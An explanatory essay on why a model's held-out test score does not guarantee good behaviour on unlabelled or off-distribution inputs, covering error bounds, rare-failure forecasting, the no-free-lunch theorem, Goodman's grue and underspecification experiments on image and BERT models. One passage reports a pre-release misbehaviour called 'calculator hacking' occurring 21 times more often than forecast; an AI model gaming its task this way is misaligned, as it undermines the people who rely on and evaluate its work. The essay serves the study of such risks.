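# Why machine-learning generalization does not guarantee good behaviour on unlabelled or off-distribution inputs

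## What a test score guarantees and what it does not

Generalization is a model's performance on inputs that were not used to train it. A model is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as a scan into a diagnosis or a written request into a reply. To build one, engineers collect a training set, D, of examples whose right answers (the labels) they know. They then run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs on D closely match the labels. People then use the model on a target set, D*, whose right answers they do not have.

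Developers judge whether a model is fit for that use by testing it on labelled examples that they kept out of training. A good score supports a precise statistical guarantee, which is enough for many ordinary applications. But the guarantee depends on how the inputs in D* relate to those in D, and it limits only the average error rate. Both restrictions matter most for AI systems whose mistakes could be severe or hard to notice.

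### Fitting a model and testing it

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output on an example is from the label. Fitting a model to D means searching for parameters that make the average loss over D small. In a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, the search takes small steps, each changing the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss.

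A low loss on D proves little by itself. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning compares two students who prepare for an exam with past papers. One memorizes every old answer and scores 100% on repeated questions, but may be unable to answer new ones. The other learns patterns and scores about 90% on both kinds. Neural networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so a perfect fit to D could come from memorizing or from learning a pattern. The held-out test is meant to distinguish between these, using labelled examples from the same source as D that were kept out of training.

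A "source" here is a probability distribution over pairs of input and label. The standard theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that they all come from the same source and that no draw influences another. A distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training data and the source of the inputs the model receives in use. An off-distribution input is of a kind that the training source rarely or never produces.

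The intended model is the input-output rule that the designers wanted D to convey. Other rules may fit D just as well, for instance one that recognizes huskies by the snow around them. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. It can come from the design of the network or from how the search moves through the possible parameters.

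### The guarantee and its numbers

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, sets out the guarantee for models that sort inputs into two classes. The true error of a model is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the source wrong. Nobody can observe this quantity, because nobody knows the source in full. The test error, the share of n held-out examples that the model gets wrong, is observable. If the examples are i.i.d., each test is like the toss of a coin whose bias is the true error, and the number of mistakes follows the binomial distribution, the ordinary law for counting heads. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

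true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Here δ is the risk the tester accepts of drawing an unusually easy test set. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. If a model gets 5% of such a test wrong, we can be 95% confident that its true error is at most 6.2%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, and reducing it to one percentage point takes roughly 15,000 (Dive into Deep Learning, *Generalization in Classification*).

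A perfect score gives a tighter bound. If the true error is p, the chance of passing n independent tests without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Setting e^(−pn) equal to δ and solving for p gives an upper limit of ln(1/δ)/n, or about 3/n at 95% confidence. Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore put the true error below about 3 in 10,000. Unlike Langford's bound, the common textbook method of adding two estimated standard deviations to the observed error fails here, because with no observed mistakes both numbers are zero and so is the resulting limit.

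The result holds for any data source and any model, however large, and the tester does not need to understand how the model works. This is why practitioners rely on tests rather than theory. According to Dive into Deep Learning, guarantees based only on how well a deep neural network fits its training set would require perhaps trillions of examples, although such networks often generalize well after seeing thousands.

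A test score is reliable only if the developers settle on the model before they see how it does on the test examples. If they try twenty models on one test set, each with a 5% risk of a misleading score, they should expect about one misleading score. The risk grows if they design each model in response to the last result. The textbook adds that worst-case analyses of such reuse may be too pessimistic, and that a fresh test set solves the problem.

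A failure of the i.i.d. condition has no comparable fix. Langford says the only unverifiable assumption in his framework is that examples are drawn independently from the source, and that every result depends on it. If the inputs in use come from a different source, the mathematics gives no bound for them, not even a weaker one, without a further assumption about how the two sources are related.

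### Averages and rare failures

Even when the i.i.d. condition holds, the guarantee covers only an average error rate, which counts trivial and disastrous mistakes equally. A limit of 3 failures in 10,000 still allows 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. That is excellent for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but the acceptable number may be zero for a system that can delete a database or give instructions for making a poison.

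A model can give good answers throughout training and still be likely to give a catastrophic one later. Suppose that people check a model's answers to N training examples, and the model then answers 10N further questions from the same source. Each answer, checked or not, is catastrophic with probability 1/(10N) and good otherwise. The chance that all N checked answers are good is (1 − 1/(10N))^N, close to e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the 10N later answers is 1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^(10N), close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Since the answers are independent, the chance of both is about 57%.

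The model in this example need not fail at random. A fault triggered only by one unusual kind of request would produce the same figures, provided such requests make up the same share of the source. More testing helps, but a tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once would need about 30N checked answers, three times as many as the model will give over its whole period of use.

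This matters at the scale of commercial systems. Test sets for language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. It estimates the probability that a given query produces a harmful reply, which may be tiny without being zero, instead of recording whether a single reply was harmful. It then converts these probabilities into scores. According to the statistics of extremes, the highest scores should rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so a line fitted to the ten highest scores in a small test can be extended to a much larger deployment. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within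 a factor of ten of the true figure.

A factor of ten is large for high-stakes decisions, and the method's forecasts for the single most dangerous query were too low about a third of the time. The method also requires evaluators to know which behaviour they are looking for.

Failures that nobody has thought of require a different calculation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that ecologists could use to estimate the chance that the next animal they meet belongs to a species they have not yet recorded. Here, kinds of failure take the place of species. After each test, the procedure gives an upper limit on the probability that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. Developers can stop testing whenever that limit is low enough without invalidating the result.

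Li and colleagues tried this on 4,961 sessions of coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 randomly drawn sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below one in ten. Sorting the failures into fewer kinds would have lowered that number, and they say the exercise differs from real pre-release testing in several ways. Still, one in ten is a weak assurance for so many tests. They also point out that if an event too rare to detect can do unbounded harm, no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm.

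### Unlabelled inputs, with and without a shift

So far D* has shared its source with D. A lack of labels does not by itself invalidate the average guarantee. A hospital with a million archived scans might pick 20,000 at random, pay radiologists to label them, train a model on half of these and test it on the other half. The guarantee still applies to the 980,000 unlabelled scans, because chance alone decided which scans were labelled. If doubts arise later, the hospital can pay to have another few thousand randomly chosen scans labelled.

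Suppose the hospital sells the model to a clinic with different patients. The source of the scans has changed, so the old test score no longer bounds the error rate. If the difference is known exactly, the score can be corrected. For example, children might make up 10% of the test scans and 40% of the clinic's. Counting each mistake on a child four times and each mistake on an adult two-thirds of a time then gives a fair estimate of the clinic's error rate, as long as the scans of children at both places are alike. Li and colleagues build this kind of weighting into their procedure. They state that the ratio of how often an input occurs in use to how often it occurs in testing must be known and must stay below a fixed number. If the test included no children, weighting could not correct the score, because there would be no results for children to weight.

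Often nobody knows the ratio, but the right answers become available later. Tomorrow's weather shows whether today's forecast was right, and a biopsy can confirm or rule out many diagnoses. The guarantee is still missing when the model is used, but developers can find and correct its errors afterwards, which limits the damage to what happens in the meantime.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI handles a mild shift of this kind. The researchers take recent real conversations, remove the last reply, have an unreleased model write a new one, and count how often it misbehaves. After the release they repeat the count on live traffic. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a behaviour called "calculator hacking", which was 21 times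 as common as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 replies against 1.7).

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, more than from changes in users' conversations. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Inputs therefore seem to drift slowly enough between successive versions of one product for a test on recent traffic to remain informative. Such a test is less informative about rare events. The researchers put the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, or 300 cases in 10 million replies, and still regard traditional stress tests as crucial for such risks.

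The later count is also only as good as the judge, in this case another language model with written instructions. For some questions no adequate judge exists, before or after the fact. A model might learn from mathematical arguments that experts can follow and then assess arguments that no expert can follow. It might recommend a policy whose effects will take decades to appear, or report on a computer system too complicated for anyone to inspect. If its answers are wrong, nobody records an error, and a second model with quite different answers could look just as good. Reviewers can still say whether an answer seems right, but a score based on their impressions measures how convincing the answers are. Imitative generalization is a proposal to address this problem by having people, rather than the network, apply the lessons of D to D*.

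### Why missing labels and shift tend to come together

Questions that lack labels are unlikely to resemble labelled ones in every other respect, because labels are usually missing for reasons that depend on the question. Some questions are too hard for the available experts. Others would cost too much to answer, for example because they need a long trial or a team of specialists. Still others concern the future. The labelled examples are therefore disproportionately easy, cheap to label and about the past. For questions about the future, the relation between input and answer may also have changed by the time the answer arrives.

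Elementary probability makes the point exact. For any input x,

P(x | unlabelled) / P(x | labelled) = [ P(unlabelled | x) / P(labelled | x) ] × [ P(labelled) / P(unlabelled) ].

When inputs are chosen for labelling at random, as in the hospital's archive, the right-hand side equals 1 for every x and the two groups come from the same source. When nobody can label a certain kind of question, P(labelled | x) is zero for those questions and the ratio on the left has no upper limit. This is exactly the case in which a test score cannot be reweighted.

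The connection is only a tendency. Developers can sometimes pay for a random sample of expensive labels or wait for a sample of outcomes, and an ordinary test can then cover some questions that it previously could not. It still cannot cover the part of D* for which no amount of money or time would produce a trustworthy label.

### The argument in four premises

For that part of D*, a high test score is weak evidence of good behaviour. This does not mean that bad behaviour is likely, since a model may well generalize as its designers hoped. The claim is that the score does not give them sufficient reason to count on it. The argument has four premises, and someone who rejects it has to find fault with at least one:

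1. The data leave several models open. The intended model and at least one unintended alternative fit D equally well, and do equally well on a held-out test from the same source, but give different answers on D*.
2. The inductive bias decides among them. Since the labels cannot separate these models, the outcome depends on features of the learning procedure that have nothing to do with the labels.
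3. Nobody chose that bias for safety. Engineers adopted today's networks and training methods largely because they learn efficiently and score well on tests, and those tests cannot distinguish the models in question.
4. Nobody can check the result where it matters. On the inputs where the models disagree, people have no right answers with which to notice that training has returned the wrong one.

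## Why the training data do not single out the intended model

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the task of identifying dog breeds in photographs to show how an unwanted rule can fit D as well as the intended one. In her example, every husky in D stands on snow, but some huskies in D* stand on grass. One rule that fits D is that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. Another is that a photograph shows a husky if the lower half of the image is mostly white. As long as no other breed in D stands on snow, both rules label every training photograph correctly, but only the first correctly labels a husky on grass.

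A held-out test from the same source as D cannot separate the two rules, and more data of the same kind may not help, because that source may almost never include a husky on grass. Even if one appeared among 10,000 test photographs, the snow rule would score 99.99%.

Developers who noticed the problem could add photographs of other breeds on snow. These would contradict the snow rule, but not the rule that a husky is a wolf-like dog on snow. Photographs of huskies on grass would contradict both. Adding them is a sensible remedy for dog breeds, but someone has to think of including grass, and people have to be able to label the new photographs. Developers therefore cannot use this remedy for the part of D* that nobody can label.

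### Counting the rules that fit

When the inputs are simple enough, we can count exactly how many rules fit a given D. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) do this in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* for bowls of oatmeal with three yes-or-no features. We can do the same for photographs of dogs, describing each with three bits: whether the dog looks like a wolf, whether it stands on grass (rather than snow), and whether it wears a collar. There are then 2³ = 8 possible inputs. Each can be labelled "husky" (H) or "other" (O), so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

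Suppose D contains six of the eight inputs. The two missing inputs are wolf-like dogs on grass, one without a collar (110) and one with a collar (111). Four of the 256 rules fit all six labels, and they differ only in how they label 110 and 111. A learner has to choose one of these four rules, and any of them could be the true one. The table shows how many of the two unseen inputs the learner labels correctly in each case.

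| Learner's labels for 110, 111 | Truth: H, H | Truth: H, O | Truth: O, H | Truth: O, O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H, O | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| O, H | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| O, O | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A learner that settles on "wolf-like dog" is in the top row, and one that settles on "wolf-like dog on snow" is in the bottom row. Averaged over the four possible true labelings, every learner, including these two, gets one of the two unseen inputs right.

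Each further label halves the number of rules that fit the data, but with realistic inputs this makes little difference. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels. A million labelled images would leave almost all of these unlabelled, and the number of rules that fit would still be 2 raised to a power of about 10³⁰.

The general result is the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, developed in detail. Take a finite set of possible inputs and two possible labels. A learning algorithm A is any procedure that turns D into a rule. Its off-training-set error is the probability that this rule mislabels an input drawn from outside D. Suppose that every labelling f of the inputs is equally probable. Then for every algorithm A, and every choice of training inputs that omits at least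 one possible input,

average over f of [ off-training-set error of A(D) ] = 1/2.

The theorem holds because, for any input outside D, half of the labellings that agree with D give it one label and half give it the other, so whichever label A chooses is wrong in half of them. This is true whatever the probabilities of the inputs, provided every wrong label counts as one error. Wolpert found that under some other measures, such as squared error, certain algorithms have a built-in advantage.

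The theorem applies even to absurd algorithms. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, hides part of D, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most errors. The two do equally well outside D when averaged over all labellings.

The theorem is compatible with the guarantee for held-out tests, which holds for any source, because the two average over different things. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) explains this difference for guarantees of this general kind. The guarantee fixes the true labelling and averages over the examples that might have been drawn, whereas the theorem fixes the examples and averages over labellings. If all labellings were equally probable, hardly any model would score well on a large test of new inputs. A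 score of 95% on 10,000 new examples is therefore strong evidence of a more orderly world, at least for someone who had not already ruled one out. It is not evidence for the dog rule over the snow rule, since both would earn that score.

The first premise does not depend on the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald drop the average and keep the weaker result that for any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly while another such algorithm does well. In the table, if the truth is O, O, the learner in the top row gets both unseen inputs wrong and the learner in the bottom row gets both right. Every such algorithm must therefore have some inductive bias, and its success depends on whether that bias suits the situation, though the result does not establish how often the bias is suitable.

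### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem for ordinary reasoning in the mid-twentieth century. Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green. Each one seems to support the conclusion that all emeralds are green. The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* show that the same reasoning also leads to a conflicting conclusion. Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. All thousand emeralds are grue, so by the same reasoning all emeralds are grue, which implies that the ones nobody has yet seen are blue.

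The two conclusions rest on the same thousand observations but differ on every emerald still in the ground. Almost everyone accepts the first and rejects the second. Something other than the evidence must explain this preference, since the evidence is the same for both.

Whether "green" or "grue" has a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with, so the date does not show that "grue" is the artificial one. The word "bleen" applies to blue things already observed and to green things not yet observed. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if already observed, and bleen if not", so the date would be in the definition of "green". Goodman called predicates that support inferences to new cases projectible, and his riddle is what distinguishes them from other predicates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the difficulty as one of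 specifying what induction is. Even if we were assured that past patterns will continue, we would not know which of the many to continue.

"Wolf-like dog on snow" is constructed like "grue". It agrees with the intended rule on everything in D and differs from it elsewhere. People who know about dogs reject it immediately because they expect a breed to depend on the animal's body. A neural network starts training without this expectation. Its input is a grid of pixel values, from which whiteness is easy to compute, while resemblance to a wolf takes many steps. A person's expectations favour the dog rule over the snow rule even if the person has never seen a husky, but Barnes thinks that a network's design probably gives the dog rule no advantage.

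The snow rule is a more practical concern than grue because a learning procedure might find it. Goodman's argument requires only that grue be logically possible, and no one worries that a real scientist will adopt it.

### Measuring the difference between the two sources

Developers do have one further resource, the unlabelled inputs in D*. They might hope to measure how far these differ from the inputs in D, and then to bound the error in use. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this kind for cases such as a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then has to serve a new one. Let 𝓗 be the set of rules that the learner can return. For every rule h in 𝓗,

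error of h in use ≤ error of h on the training source + ½d + λ.

The error on the training source is the quantity that a held-out test estimates, so D provides everything needed for it.

The divergence d measures how far the inputs in use differ from the training inputs, as far as the rules in 𝓗 can register the difference. Take two rules in 𝓗 and find how often they disagree on inputs from the training source, then how often they disagree on inputs met in use. The largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. Estimating it takes no labels, because it involves only what the rules output. A practical approximation is to mix inputs from both sources and train a classifier to tell which source each came from. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. (The full theorem adds a correction for estimating d from a limited sample.)

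The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single rule in 𝓗 achieves when its error on the training source is added to its error on D*. Nobody can estimate λ without labels from D*, because the second error depends on them.

In the dog example, suppose 𝓗 contains only the dog rule and the snow rule, and 30% of the photographs in D* show huskies on grass. The rules never disagree on the training source but disagree 30% of the time in use, so ½d is 0.30. The dog rule is right everywhere, so λ is zero. The bound then limits the error in use to 30% for both rules, which is exactly right for the snow rule but far too high for the dog rule, whose error is zero. Because all the terms are the same for both rules, developers cannot use the bound to choose between them.

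We could set λ to zero only because we knew the right answers. Suppose the wolf-like dogs on grass were malamutes, a breed that resembles the husky. The snow rule would then be correct, and λ would again be zero. If half of those dogs were malamutes and half were huskies, each rule would be wrong about 15% of the photographs in use, and λ would be 0.15. The labels in D and the first two terms of the bound would be the same in all three cases, so developers without labels from D* could not tell which case they faced.

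Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that if no single rule does well on both sources, training on one cannot be expected to produce a good rule for the other. In the applications they have in mind, they expect λ, the combined error of the best single rule on both sources, to be small, since users mostly agree about what counts as spam and a noun in a newspaper is usually a noun elsewhere. That judgement is reasonable for email and grammar, but it is not based on a measurement of λ. They also show how to combine a large labelled sample from the training source with a small one from the target. The small sample helps a great deal when it can be obtained.

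The divergence term is also a problem for large neural networks. A network flexible enough to fit random labels can represent two rules that agree on every input in a training sample and disagree on every input in a sample from D*, provided the samples share no inputs. The estimate of ½d is then 1, its largest possible value, so the bound allows a model to be wrong on every input from D*, even if λ is small. To get a useful bound, developers would have to assume that training will return only some of the rules the network can represent, which is an assumption about the inductive bias of training.

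### The objection that the world has structure

Neural networks often generalize well to inputs they have never seen, so any argument that makes this look like an accident must contain a mistake. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) trace the mistake to averaging over all labellings equally. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of data. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of strings can be shortened by k bits or more, so at most about one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. An equal average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

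Real data differ from data with random labels. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections and tabular datasets. They counted the size of the compressed network plus the corrections needed to recover every label exactly. For most of the datasets, this total was well below the size of the raw labels, which would be extremely unlikely if the labels were random.

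They also argue that networks have a general bias towards data with short descriptions. They trained networks designed for photographs on tables of advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged as images. A bound based on the networks' compressed size accounted for most of their performance, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, assigned much higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and even untrained language models with random parameters had some of the same bias. If both the world and the networks are biased towards simplicity, that would explain why machine learning succeeds.

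*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) develops the theory behind this view. Older advice was to prevent memorization by restricting the rules a model can represent. Wilson recommends allowing every rule but preferring some to others, which he calls a soft inductive bias. In one example, he fits points with a high-order polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, and the training loss includes a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the points lie on a straight line, countless curves pass through all of them, but the penalty selects the line. If the points follow a more complicated curve, the model can still use the higher powers. In his experiments, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial, for every amount of data and every level of complexity he tried.

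A preference of this kind also yields a guarantee. Give each rule h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of training examples. The formula resembles the one for held-out tests, with an extra charge, ln(1/P(h)), for choosing the rule after seeing the examples. If P favours short descriptions, a rule that compresses to C bits has a charge of at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C. A model that fits a million examples perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits would have a true error of at most 5.9%, with 95% confidence and without any held-out test. Wilson reports that researchers have obtained informative bounds of this type for models with billions of parameters. Earlier guarantees based on the fit to the training set were far too weak for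 that.

The objection is also philosophical. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that averaging uniformly over labellings itself makes a strong assumption about the world, that the past is no guide to the future. Wolpert had argued that users of an algorithm must show that it does better than chance in their world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must first justify the uniform average, and that he has not done so.

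### What the objection leaves open

The objection succeeds against the claim that all learning algorithms are equally good in practice, but Wolpert does not make that claim. He describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions, and says explicitly that the theorems do not recommend it as a description of the world. In his account, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. His formula for this is an inner product. For each pairing of an answer with a possible truth, it multiplies the weight the algorithm gives the answer, the probability of the truth, and the loss from any mismatch, then adds up the results. In a world with structure, some algorithms do better than others, but knowing that a particular algorithm is one of them also requires knowing that its preferences match that structure. Goldblum and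 colleagues offer evidence of such a match, so the two sides differ less on this point than they first appear to.

Both sides also accept that the data alone do not single out one solution. Wilson defines a soft inductive bias as a preference between solutions "even if they fit the data equally well". His explanation of why networks succeed relies on the first premise and part of the second, since it assumes that many such solutions exist and that something other than the labels determines which one a network learns.

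People still disagree about whether a bias towards simplicity selects the intended model. In the three-bit case, choosing the shortest description does pick the right row of the table. "Wolf-like dog" mentions one feature, "wolf-like dog on snow" mentions two, and the other two completions also need the collar. This supports the objection, and similar cases may be common.

But the example supplied "looks like a wolf" as a ready-made feature. In a language of pixel values, the snow rule needs little more than a sum of brightness over half the image and a threshold, whereas the dog rule needs a long description. A rule's complexity always depends on the language used to describe it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that changing the language changes the complexity of any string by no more than a fixed constant. That constant hardly matters for a large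 dataset, but it can exceed the difference in complexity between two short rules. One language may therefore make the dog rule simpler and another the snow rule, much as the choice of vocabulary determines whether "green" or "grue" is simpler.

Wilson's guarantee does not resolve this, because it assumes independent examples and bounds the average error on the source that produced them. Both husky rules have zero training error, so if the snow rule has the shorter description, it gets the better bound. That bound correctly implies that the snow rule is almost never wrong on photographs from the training source. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish learning problems on which an algorithm generalizes poorly from off-distribution inputs on which a particular model fails, and their argument concerns the former. Experiments are needed to find out which rules networks tend to learn in practice,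 and how often retraining with a different random seed changes their behaviour off-distribution.

The objection is most persuasive for natural prediction tasks, where the process that labelled D also determines the right answers in D*. The physics behind yesterday's weather also governs tomorrow's, so a learner whose bias suits that physics has a good chance of predicting well even in somewhat unfamiliar conditions. The objection is less persuasive when people supply the labels and the designers want something beyond those people's judgement. Suppose experts label D without making any mistakes. "Give the true answer" and "give the answer an expert would accept" then fit D equally well, but they give different answers to questions that experts get wrong. Both rules are highly structured, unlike the noise that dominates the uniform average, so the compressibility of real data is no reason to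 expect one rule over the other.

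## Models that score the same and behave differently

The husky example shows that two rules can fit D equally well and differ on D*, but it doesn't show that this happens in real training. Researchers can test this by repeating the same training several times, changing only details that should not matter, and comparing the resulting models on unusual inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* for systems that classify photographs, read medical images and process text.

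D'Amour and colleagues use "pipeline" to mean the full procedure for training and validating a model. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test scores. This is a problem when those models behave differently in use.

Underspecification, where models with the same score behave differently, is distinct from a conflict between the score and good behaviour. Such a conflict arose in one set of skin photographs, where doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may reflect information missing from the picture, so the model with the best possible score has to rely on them. It will then do badly on patients with unmarked skin. Retraining does not help, because every high-scoring model has the same fault.

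In an underspecified pipeline, a good model can score as well as the bad ones, so the score can't ensure that the pipeline returns the good one. Separately trained models may then have different faults. The snow rule for huskies is an example of underspecification as long as the dog's body is enough to identify the breed. If some photographs in D were too blurred to show the body, relying on snow would improve the score, and the case would be a conflict instead.

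A simple model of an epidemic makes the idea exact. It has two unknown parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days τ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I follows

dI/dt = (β − 1/τ) I.

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/τ. This difference is 0.25 per day both when β = 0.35 and τ = 10 and when β = 0.75 and τ = 2. The later course of the epidemic depends on the product R = βτ, which is 3.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, or about 36% in the first case and 6% in the second. In their simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found settings that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The settings that the fitting procedure returned depended on where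 it began its search.

### Retraining image classifiers

The initial parameters of a neural network are usually random, and so is the order in which it processes the training examples. A number called the random seed determines both. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a network that differed only in their seeds, confirmed that the copies had nearly the same held-out score, and gave them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. They examined how widely the stress-test results varied, whether the held-out score predicted them, and whether the differences were larger than chance errors would produce.

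The main image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It also used 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all fine-tuned from a single version pretrained on 300 million images. The stress tests were ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage and ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

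| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about three times as much on images with altered brightness, so the seed affects some behaviours much more than others. Accuracy on ordinary images had no clear correlation with accuracy on damaged ones, so a developer who trained 50 copies and kept the one that scored best on ordinary images would have had little reason to expect it to be the most robust.

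The larger network, which was trained on more data, did much better on every stress test. But its copies still differed from one another, and on images with altered contrast they differed more than the ResNet-50 copies did.

However, the seed accounts for only a small part of the lost accuracy. Pixelation reduced ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. All 50 copies handled pixelated images badly.

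### Cameras and skin types

Two of the other systems were research models intended as precursors for medical use. The first detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from training. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more across the copies on the new camera's 287 images than on the 3,712 images in the standard test set, and the smaller sample alone was unlikely to explain the difference (z = 2.47, p = 0.007).

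Two of the copies had nearly the same relation between predicted risk and actual frequency of disease on each of the four familiar camera types, but markedly different relations on the fifth. A clinic that used the predicted risk to decide whom to refer could therefore have treated the same patients differently depending on which copy it received.

The evidence from the second system, which identifies skin conditions, is weaker. Ten copies had similar overall accuracy but differed more in their accuracy on some skin types. Small groups vary more by chance alone, so the researchers compared the results with those for randomly assembled groups of the same sizes. Accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain only for skin type IV, which had 798 images (p = 0.03). The researchers tested four skin types. If the tests were independent and there were no real effect, at least one p-value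 that low would still occur about 11% of the time. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary for a wider audience, presents the skin-type result alongside the camera result without this caution.

### One language model, a hundred fine-tunings

A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had found much wider variation in a study of text, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model that was then widely used, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained parameters. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial parameters of a small added layer that turns BERT's output into a label.

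All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset used for training. On average, a pair of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test set called HANS, designed to expose shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in D but not in general. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on ordinary text, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among these examples, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% when the second sentence swapped subject and object, and from 4% to 76% when the first sentence contained a distracting phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager saw the doctors".

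Some runs had evidently learned to use word order to a useful degree, and others hardly at all. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that a later analysis found the more and less successful models in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of low loss separated by parameter settings with higher loss. This suggests that training had reached two kinds of solution.

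D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and also varied the seed used in pretraining. They pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, and the rank correlation between that score and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to behave similarly on many of the stress tests, so pretraining had determined part of their later behaviour before fine-tuning began.

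They also tested for gender stereotypes in models that rate how similar two sentences are. In some models, the gap between a profession's similarity to "a woman" and to "a man" had a correlation of 0.7 with the share of women in that profession in the United States. In others the correlation was 0.3. Agreement with human similarity ratings was 0.87 to 0.90 for all the models, so a high score did not require a strong stereotype.

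These results support the claim that a test score does not determine how a model behaves on other inputs. They do not establish the rest of the first premise, that the intended model is among those with the same score. McCoy's best model on the word-overlap examples scored 55%, barely better than guessing, and no ResNet-50 copy was nearly as accurate on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The existence of a fully successful model with the same score is still an inference, though a plausible one for tasks that people do well using the same information.

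### Real differences and sampling noise

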